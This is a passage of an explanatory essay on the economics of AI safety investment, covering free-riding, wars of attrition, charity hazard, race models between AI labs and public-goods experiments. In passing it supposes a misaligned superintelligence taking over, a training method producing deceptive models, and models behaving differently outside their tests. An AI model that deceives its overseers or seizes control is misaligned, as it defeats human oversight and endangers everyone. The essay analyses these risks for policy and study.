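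*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies this problem when it repeats over time. It builds on the two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. Bolton and Harris added other players who face the same choice and can learn from what everyone else tries. Information then becomes a public good, so players experiment too little.

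Bolton and Harris also found an opposing incentive, which economists call the encouragement effect. Players have a reason to experiment now because promising results will lead others to experiment more later, and everyone will learn from those experiments too. A lab might run an early trial of a safeguard partly to persuade its competitors to run larger ones. The effect is absent from some later models in which a single success proves that the risky option is good. In those models, players who see each other's results give up on that option at exactly the same level of pessimism as one player alone, although the group would gain from continuing.

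Sharing results more widely can make a group less informed about difficult questions. In Ginzburg's model, voters choose how much effort to spend on checking a claim, and any voter who succeeds passes the answer to everyone in their network. Larger networks give each voter more people to learn from but less reason to make an effort. The benefit of having more people to learn from outweighs the loss of effort for facts that people usually find quickly or not at all, but not for facts that take a lot of work. If AI developers behave similarly, pooling their findings should work well for obvious faults, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a filter, but could leave them less likely to establish whether a model would behave differently outside its tests.

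Labs sometimes wait to see what others decide, before those decisions have produced any results. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, considered investors who each have private information about whether conditions are good. No investor's profit depends on what the others do, but an investor who acts reveals something about what it knows, so each has a reason to let others act first. Delay is costly, and the equilibrium is inefficient.

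The same could happen with warnings. Suppose six labs have each seen faint signs that a training method produces deceptive models. A lab that stops using the method shows the others that it takes its own evidence seriously. If all six wait for such a signal, each sees five competitors still using the method and may conclude that the others' evidence is reassuring. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people follow what others appear to believe and stop acting on what they know themselves. In Chamley and Gale's model, a cascade can make investment collapse if players can react to each other very quickly, but the danger of herding disappears when the gaps between decisions are longer. Chamley and Gale also found that beyond some point, adding players only increases the number who delay.

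Drawing on the business literature, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of entering a market late: a late entrant can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market, faces clearer regulation and may have more flexible assets. According to some of the research it cites, these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If this is also true in AI, developers would have less reason to cut corners on safety to release a product sooner.

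However, the same company can race on capabilities while waiting for others to develop safeguards. A lab that releases the most capable model early may win customers who are slow to switch. But if it develops a new monitoring system early, it has to work through the mistakes itself, and others then copy the version that works. Regulatory uncertainty is another reason to wait, since a developer that builds an expensive testing process before the rules exist may have to build another one afterwards.

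### Later AI may do the work more cheaply

Organisations also have a reason to wait if they expect AI to get better at the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a strong version of this argument. In this version, many of the problems people worry about would arise only after superintelligence exists. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making preparation for those problems pointless, while an aligned one could solve them. Alignment would therefore be the only problem that anybody needs to work on now.

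MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the argument for some kinds of work. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, then searching for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until that happens, because the AI's output will then far exceed the earlier results. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, but they would still like a few people to develop expertise in it.

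Waiting of this kind is not necessarily free-riding. In the earlier example, the work costs 10 and is worth 1 a month. Even if there were only one lab in the world, it should wait if AI will be able to do the work for 1 within about nine and a half months. Beyond that, the lost benefit is larger than the saving. A lab can therefore have a sound reason to wait eight months that doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

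But when six labs benefit, each month of delay costs the group six times as much, while the possible saving is still only 9, so waiting is worthwhile for no more than about a month and a half. A lab that waits eight months because of its own costs and benefits is being prudent for itself but ignoring the other five. Checking whether a lab would wait if it were alone can therefore rule out that it is leaving others to pay, but not that it is waiting too long.

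MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some work can't be left until later. The simplest is that a problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. AI that could help a small group seize control of a country might come before AI that could prevent this. The later AI might then be no help, because the people who seized power would control it. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption well.

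In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood for almost 60 years with little change. Institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. People also need time to learn. If humans still make the important decisions, how well they decide will depend partly on what officials and executives understood beforehand, and on who was already in office.

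Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They could therefore agree in advance that whichever built superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one country had built it, that country would have no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about power within a country, where almost everybody might support limits on a takeover until it becomes clear who could carry one out.

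They also argue that work done now can make AI useful for a problem sooner. People can collect the right data, define the questions precisely, and give governments secure systems that officials are allowed to use. Without such systems, procurement rules or privacy concerns might leave a minister with no access to advanced AI in a crisis. This complicates the argument for waiting, because an organisation that waits for AI to make the work cheap may also be relying on somebody else to do this preparation. The data and the government systems can themselves be shared goods that nobody wants to pay for.

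Alignment is the hardest case. A lab can't leave the work to an aligned superintelligence, because the work is needed to produce one. The lab could leave some of it to less capable systems that it has good reason to trust, but it would need methods for checking their results before relying on them.

### A government may rescue the unprepared

A developer might underinvest in safety because it expects the government to help after a disaster. Economists call this charity hazard, or the Samaritan's dilemma. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a government struggles to convince companies it won't rescue them, because everybody knows it will probably step in if a critical industry is about to collapse or thousands of victims need help. If the government doesn't charge for this protection, companies have less reason to protect themselves. Trout cites the banks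 that were too big to fail in 2008 as an example.

A developer that expects the government to absorb part of its losses may skip a precaution it would otherwise buy. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and reduces by 15 percentage points the chance of an accident that would cost the developer 100. The precaution is worth 15 to the developer, so the developer buys it. If the developer expects the government to absorb 40 of the loss, the precaution is worth only 9, and the developer does not buy it.

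Trout names two conditions for charity hazard in frontier AI. The possible disaster has to be large enough to bring an emergency response, and the industry has to look important enough to the economy or national security for the government to support it afterwards. The dangers experts describe, including mass-casualty weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, would meet the first condition. Trout thinks the second is becoming more likely, because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat the industry as vital.

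Besides bailing a developer out, a government might contain the damage, pay the victims, or help the developer recover with cheap loans and generous contracts. In each case taxpayers bear a cost that the developer would otherwise have faced. A developer that goes bankrupt before paying what it owes also leaves part of the cost with others, but that doesn't depend on anyone rescuing it.

The evidence on whether such rescues make organisations careless is mixed. Trout reports signs of moral hazard among insurers covered by the American government's terrorism risk programme, compared with similar programmes in other rich countries. The programme charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. But Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received fairly little charity. They relied on the government's emergency services and money,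 but the government may have recovered its costs.

After a disaster, public anger can also bring an industry punishment instead of the rescue it expected. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a political and regulatory backlash hurt the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. Trout observes that anyone who expects a similar reaction to an AI disaster should expect less charity hazard. The prospect of a backlash gives the whole industry a reason to prevent accidents, but it may hurt careful companies as much as careless ones, so each company can still leave some of the prevention to the others.

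Charity hazard is probably strongest for disasters that are serious but survivable. A government can pay for a damaged power grid, but it can't compensate anyone for human extinction, so no company could sensibly plan on being rescued from it. A developer that neglects the most extreme risks more likely expects other developers to deal with them, or doubts that they are real.

### Deadlines and lead times

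A fixed deadline can prevent a war of attrition. Bilodeau and Slivinski assume that players benefit from the work only until a known date. Suppose two labs would each gain 1 a month from a finished piece of work, but only until month 36. Doing the work would cost the first lab 10 and the second 8. With discounting at 1 per cent a month, the first lab has no reason to do it after about month 25.5, because too little time would be left to recover the cost. The second would still do it until about month 27.7.

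Both labs can work this out. Between those two dates, the second lab knows that nobody else will do the work, so it does the work at once. Just before month 25.5, the first lab therefore prefers to wait, and the second lab, knowing this, does the work then. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date back to the first day, so the second lab does the work immediately. In general, other things being equal, the volunteer is the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, or the one who will enjoy the benefit for longest.

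The result depends on both labs knowing each other's costs and the final date. It is most plausible when the date is public, as with a product launch or a summit. Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and competing labs may not know each other's costs.

A deadline has a very different effect if somebody will be forced to do the work when it passes, which is the situation Morath studied. Suppose a government announces that it will pick one of two equal labs by lot and make it pay 10. Without discounting, a lab that waits *m* months for the draw loses *m* in benefits and pays 5 on average. Paying now costs 10, so neither lab will volunteer in the last five months before the draw. With six labs, nobody volunteers in the last eight. A distant draw therefore leaves a long period in which nothing happens. A government that intends to force a lab to pay should hold the draw soon, because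 if it is only one month away, each of the two labs loses 6 on average, compared with 10 in an open-ended war of attrition.

When labs don't know when a dangerous system will appear, they have to weigh the chance that it appears before they act. Suppose the work's only use is to save each lab from losing 100 when the system appears, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that it does. Two labs will then wait about six months on average if the system doesn't appear first, and there is a 6 per cent chance that it appears before either has acted. With six labs, that chance is 9 per cent.

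If the danger doubles to 2 per cent a month, two labs wait only about three months, and the chance that the system arrives before they act is still about 6 per cent. But this depends on the labs judging the danger correctly. If the true chance is 2 per cent a month and they believe it is 0.5 per cent, they wait more than a year on average and have a 22 per cent chance of being too late. Labs that disagree about how soon superintelligence will come may also wait for each other, because those that expect it later see no urgency and those that expect it sooner hope somebody else will do the preparation.

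Work that takes a long time increases the risk because it finishes later and because labs wait longer to start it. Suppose the work from the last example takes a year, and the chance of the danger arriving is again 1 per cent a month. The protection now begins a year after a lab pays for it, so it is worth less to the lab when deciding whether to pay, and so is starting a month sooner. Two labs wait about eight and a half months before starting, instead of about six. The chance that the danger arrives before the work is finished rises from 6 per cent to 18 per cent. If one of the labs had started on the first day, that chance would still have been 11 per cent.

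Deadlines also affect how labs learn from each other. In the example of the safeguard that might not work, waiting for a competitor's results was worth 7.5 and acting now was worth 2.5. If the safeguard is useless once the danger has arrived, waiting is still better unless there is more than a two-thirds chance that the danger comes before the waiting lab can install it. A lab can therefore have a strong reason to wait even when the risk is severe. A longer installation time raises that chance, so a lab that can copy a competitor's work in a week can wait longer than one that needs a year.

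Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, modelled teams whose members know privately whether their own efforts have succeeded. While the deadline is far away, members who haven't succeeded free-ride on the others. When the deadline is close, members who have succeeded stop revealing this, because their partners might then work less. A lab that solved its part of a joint safety project could keep quiet for the same reason, and its partners might waste time on that part.

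Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive makes it risky to leave work to later AI. The system that could do the work easily may be the same one that makes it necessary, or may arrive only shortly before that one. If a defence takes two years to build and install, AI that can design it in an afternoon is useful only if the building and installation can be sped up too. This is sometimes possible for software, but probably not for treaties, factories or the training of officials. An organisation may therefore have good reason to leave the design of a defence until later, but no good reason to delay building the factory it needs.

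A long lead time also limits what a rescuer can do. In an emergency, a government can provide money within days, but not research that takes years or staff who understand the systems involved. A company that understood this would rely on rescue to cover its financial losses and still pay for slow work that would protect it. It would have little reason to start slow work that mainly protects other people, even if it expected a rescue to come too late.

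## Models of competing AI developers

Economists have mostly modelled AI developers as rivals in a race, where the main danger is that everyone goes too fast. The missing contribution in these models is usually restraint on speed.

Two forces keep developers from slowing down enough. The first is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. A developer that ignores it is free-riding in the ordinary sense, because much of the benefit of its restraint would go to others. The second is the contest for a prize, such as market leadership, that goes to whoever arrives first. A developer that slows down is less likely to win the prize, but slowing down doesn't lose the prize for the group, because some company will win it at any speed.

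### Early work on AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero.

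Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Each values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions and wins. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If each team placed no value on the other's victory, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2. If the teams were equally capable, both would cut safety to zero.

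In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information can increase it too, because teams that don't know how they compare with their rivals may keep some precautions that they would drop if they learned that a rival was level with them. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow.

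Askell and colleagues asked in 2019 what would make companies cooperate, by which they meant keeping up an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact. They identified five factors:

- high trust, meaning confidence that the other company will cooperate
- shared upside, a large gain when both cooperate
- low exposure, a small loss from cooperating alone
- low advantage, a small gain from exploiting a rival that cooperates
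- shared downside, a bad result for both when neither cooperates.

If *p* is the chance that the other company cooperates, a company should cooperate when

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *d*

where *a* is the value of mutual cooperation, *b* of cooperating alone, *c* of exploiting a cooperator and *d* of mutual defection. With values of 10, 2, 8 and 5, a company needs to be more than 60 per cent confident in its rival. If both companies come to see an unrestrained race as more dangerous, and *d* falls to 3, they need only 33 per cent. If exploiting a cooperator is worth 12, no amount of trust is enough.

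According to a footnote in the same work, trust makes cooperation less likely in games where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a lab that is sure its rival will publish a test has no reason to publish one itself. Building trust between developers may therefore help them slow down together but also make each more willing to leave one-off jobs to the others.

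Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and pressure from customers make those companies bear more of the cost of a failure. They expected all three to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

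### A prize that is not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI's arrival.

In one model of competing AI developers, splitting the industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, even if total resources stay the same. Each firm shifts some of its resources from safety to speed because it has more rivals to beat. Superintelligence then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

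They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. In a larger market, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is one half whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is then 50 − 75, or −25. If neither of two firms raced, each would get zero. But if one is going to race, the other can expect −75 if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of winning. So it joins, and both have an expected payoff of −50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar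 situation the "suicide region".

The result depends on two assumptions, that a firm can't protect itself by leaving and that its entry doesn't make a catastrophe much more likely. If joining the race raised the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 70 per cent, the second firm's expected payoff would be 15 − 105, or −90, and it would do better to stay out. A company that believes its own participation hardly changes the risk can therefore persuade itself to join a race it would like to see stopped. This also helps explain why company leaders warn about AI and ask for regulation while they keep building. In the example, a rule that stopped everyone would be worth 50 to each firm.

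In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the industry is below the critical market size, where firms may put some of the extra resources into safety, but less safe if the industry is above it. This result is theoretical, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not say how many firms would be too many in the actual industry.

### The contest and the hazard externality

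The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each force contributes to the hurry. In the paper's model, three labs go through a takeoff period that starts with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

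A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them. If they survive, each keeps a business of fixed value, and one also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize, from a third when all three are level to 55 per cent when it is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

Delay can reduce risk in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. The question for a lab is how much risk a month of delay has to remove before the delay is worthwhile. Gan calls this the lab's hurdle and measures it in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing lab it is

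*N* · *r* + *κ* · (*N* − 1) · *π*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, a prize share of one half and a *κ* of 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month.

In Gan's model, a common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. The hurdle under this rule is only 0.25 per cent. The joint payoff includes the whole hazard, and moving the prize from one lab to another does not increase it.

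| Case | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of these points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent.

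The order makes so much difference because the two forces multiply each other. Impatience alone makes saving a month worth 0.25 per cent to a lab, and the contest raises that to 2.75 per cent, eleven times as much. Each lab also bears only a third of the hazard its own research adds, so a month of delay must remove three times as much risk before the lab accepts it. Together, these factors make the racing hurdle 33 times that of the common rule. In this baseline the contest has a larger effect than the labs' disregard for the risk to others, but labs race at 50 per cent only when both are present.

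#### What the numbers depend on

These figures are illustrative calibrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The calculation gives a strong contest because impatience and the hazard externality, at 0.75 per cent a month, can't explain such fast racing when a month of delay would remove 8.3 per cent. Evidence that a head start is worth less in AI than the model implies would undermine this result.

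When Gan assumes a lower chance of catastrophe at full speed, 25 per cent, the contest explains 69 per cent of the gap if it is counted first, 20 per cent if it is counted second, and 44 per cent on average. A month of delay then removes less risk, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. This contest multiplies a lab's private reason to hurry by only about 2.3, compared with a factor of three for the externality. If the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 per cent, impatience and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed.

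The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress in the meantime. If it made none, each extra month would only add exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

The most important assumption for free-riding is probably who counts as "others". In Gan's model they are the other two labs. The model leaves out the public's losses, even in the common rule, which maximises the labs' joint payoff. Suppose the world's losses from a catastrophe were eleven times the three labs' combined losses. A lab that had to bear the full harm from its own research would then have a hurdle of 2.75 divided by 11, or 0.25 per cent. It would slow down to the pace of the common rule even with the contest still in place. Eleven times looks low for a catastrophe that threatened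 everyone alive. The finding that the contest matters more therefore concerns the labs' failure to serve their own joint interest. It doesn't show that the contest matters more than the risk they impose on everyone else.

#### More labs and open research

Gan agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that more competitors make a race riskier, but gives each lab its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool among them. With two labs, each uses 11 per cent of its computing power for capability research. That share rises to 50 per cent with three labs and reaches the model's limit of 95 per cent with four, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, each lab may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

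In Gan's model, if all three labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move all three forward together, so each would weigh the hazard to the industry against the benefit of earlier arrival, as under the common rule. The model leaves out any private cost of doing the research. Such a cost would give each lab a reason to free-ride on the others' work, which would slow progress further. Real publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals, so the result is better read as an explanation of the race than as a plan for ending it.

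### When one lab slows down

If one lab's restraint crowded out its rivals' restraint, the rivals would respond by speeding up. Gan tested this by fixing one lab's research share and letting the other two labs choose theirs.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk with one lab restrained | Risk if the same limit bound all three | Share of the common rule's benefit |
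|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one lab holds back, its rivals also slow down, from 50 per cent to between 35 and 46 per cent, so one lab's restraint does not reduce theirs. It is still a poor substitute for a common rule. When the restrained lab almost stops, the risk falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent. By Gan's hazard formula, it would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if the rivals had not slowed down, so most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab's own system being safer.

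When one of three labs shows a small amount of restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times an ordinary lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic, and found that a firm that can credibly commit to moving cautiously may lead its competitors to slow down and leave everyone better off. A careful company therefore can't assume that its rivals will slow down too.

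Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading companies voluntarily accepted safety controls and audits. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose its speed and does not change the gain from going faster. Audits could still lower risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs would put all the rest into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to 4 per cent.

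The audits' 54 per cent is much worse than that 4 per cent, but slightly better than one lab achieves by nearly stopping. It is also a large reduction for an agreement that lets every lab keep its place in the race. However, the accord doesn't require a fivefold increase in safety work, and Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work.

### Pacing and hidden progress

Labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is a risk only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

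The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. When the risk is low, firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain pacing, since each would earn more by racing, whatever the other did. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a leader facing a reckless rival would still rather slow down for a while. At intermediate risk, pacing and permanent racing are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do, although both firms would be better off pacing.

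In one example, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 in the model's units if they pace together and 0.34 if they race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. This loss is small, but it is enough to rule out slowing down alone. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

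The firms can hold the agreement together by threatening that if either breaks the pace, both will race from then on. The threat works only if a firm notices the other's breach, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's systems only when they deploy them, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret during the delay and build a lead that its rival can never close. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Hidden progress is most damaging when racing is only moderately dangerous. With the profit and safety figures from the same example and a constant hazard above the threshold, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the firms tolerate a delay about seven times as long.

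Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator monitor their internal progress. The monitored firm gives up the chance to cheat, which gives its rival less reason to race. The result depends on the firms' own potential losses being large enough to deter them, because firms in the model care only about profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

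### Waiting for a rival to stop or to go first

In the pacing game, a firm that slows down can later resume. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the case where stopping is permanent. Two firms advance at the same speed, the risk of disaster comes only from advancing, and each firm keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built. When the risk is high compared with the profit from another step, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

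If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, the outcome is reasonably good. At some point, a firm can stop because it knows its rival will see this and won't want to continue alone. Competition still pushes the technology to that point, possibly further than a monopolist would take it.

If each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each would like to stop second. The firm that stops second moves ahead during the delay, keeps that progress, and also benefits from the end of the danger. The race then becomes a war of attrition, except that waiting means continuing to build. Each firm tries to free-ride on the other's restraint, stopping only after it sees that the other has stopped.

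Fudenberg and Koh also allow for doubt about whether the rival would ever stop. If trust is low enough, the firms race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, improving transparency can at first make matters worse. When news travels faster, a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does, so a firm that would have stopped at once now waits. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still. An inspection scheme that reported rivals' decisions after months might therefore be worse than no scheme, although this holds only if firms cannot reverse a decision to stop.

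Firms may also wait for each other before releasing a product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that choose between deploying an AI system now and testing it privately for one period. Deployment shows whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The first to deploy gains a larger share of the market. Because AI companies build similar systems, one firm's experience also reveals something about the other firm's system.

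Competition can make firms deploy earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit. They rush when being first is very valuable, and more readily when their systems are similar, because if one firm's system is worth racing to deploy, the other's is then more likely to be too. They hold back when private testing is unreliable and they could learn whether the system is safe by watching a rival launch. For a given first-mover advantage, firms rush when the chance that the system is unsafe is low, wait for each other when it is higher, and would not deploy early under any arrangement when it is higher still.

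This kind of waiting is free-riding on information, as in the slot machine experiments that Bolton and Harris analysed. But it isn't necessarily bad for the public. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would greatly harm society, it is generally best for neither firm to deploy in the first period. A firm that waits for its rival to take the risk is then doing what a regulator would want, provided the rival also waits. The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe system stops the harm, which might not be true of a superintelligent one.

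### Safety research in the models

Most race models reveal little about free-riding on research, because the developers in them cannot use one another's safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises by itself. Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, safety improves at the same rate for both players, and neither chooses that rate. The paper's proposed extension gives each player its own safety budget, which affects only the risk from its own system. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms choose how much to spend on safety, but each firm trades that spending against its own speed. In these models, developers can free-ride only on one another's restraint and on the safety of one another's systems. The models do not represent a lab that stops publishing alignment research because it expects a competitor to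 publish it.

Tsoy's supply-chain model, which involves no race, comes closer to that problem. The provider decides how much safety training to give its language model, then bargains over access fees with the firms that will use it. Those firms may add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. The provider's training makes the model safer for every firm, while any training a firm adds helps only that firm. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk.

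The provider may spend too little because it has to share the gains. Suppose an extra round of training costs 10 and saves each of three firms 5. The training is worth 15 in total, but if bargaining leaves the provider with half of any gain, it receives 7.5 and doesn't do the training. A provider that could capture more of the surplus would have more reason to pay. The firms that use the model tend to spend more than is best for the industry as a whole, since a safer product takes sales from competitors.

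This problem is still milder than the one a lab faces when it publishes research, because Tsoy's provider can refuse access to a firm that won't pay. A published technique also makes safety cheaper for competitors, which might help them catch up.

Gan roughly calculates how much shared research would help labs that keep racing. If safety research produced a quarter more knowledge each month, perhaps because labs pooled their findings, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed. But the labs respond to the lower risk by going faster, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent, which loses about a quarter of the benefit. If research instead produced a quarter less, perhaps because each lab had left it to the others, the risk would rise to about 86 per cent at the same speed and to 89 per cent after the labs sped up to their limit.

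## Laboratory experiments on contributing and waiting

In the models so far, each party works out its most profitable move and makes it. Experimenters test this assumption by paying people to play simplified versions of the games. People are more generous than the models predict, but much of their generosity depends on what others do. In games about avoiding a disaster, a small change in what players know can eliminate most of that generosity.

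### Why contributions decline

In a standard public-goods game, each of four players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it. A contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. A free rider among three full contributors ends with 44.

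Players typically begin by contributing about half their money, then contribute less and less over later rounds, whereas selfish players would contribute nothing from the start. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) looked for an explanation by asking 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three players. A random draw decided whose answers would count, so every answer could affect real earnings, which averaged about $21. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

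Half of the students, 22 in all, were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most gave somewhat less. Thirteen students, or about 30 per cent, would contribute nothing whatever the others did. Another six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

With this mix of people, contributions can decline even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose one player never contributes, and the other three are slightly selfish, each contributing 90 per cent of the average that the rest of the group contributed in the previous round. If these three start at 10 tokens each, they each contribute 6 in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 0.8 in the sixth. If all four players started at 10 and followed the 90 per cent rule, contributions would fall more slowly, to 5.9 each in the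 sixth round.

A company that cuts its safety team after its competitors cut theirs may be a conditional cooperator rather than a free rider. It might restore its team if it saw the others restore theirs, which a pure free rider would not do. But a conditional cooperator can respond only to what it sees, and a competitor's safety work is much harder to see than the tokens other players contribute in an experiment. Companies that underestimate each other's efforts could all cut back even though none of them wanted to.

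### Punishing free riders, and contributors

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players see what everyone in their group had contributed and then pay to reduce others' earnings. Punishing others earned a player no money, so a selfish player would never do it, and the threat of punishment should have had no effect.

Players punished free riders heavily, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's standard. Under the threat of punishment, contributions could rise to almost full cooperation and stay there. Fehr and Gächter linked this willingness to punish to anger at free riders. An angry student in an experiment can immediately spend a few tokens on punishment, but an executive who wants to punish a competitor has to justify the expense to people who may not be angry.

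Players don't always aim their punishment at free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a game of this kind in 16 cities. In some cities, players also paid to punish people who had contributed more than they did. Where this was common, the option to punish raised cooperation little, if at all. Some of this punishment may have been revenge, since low contributors could guess that high contributors had punished them earlier.

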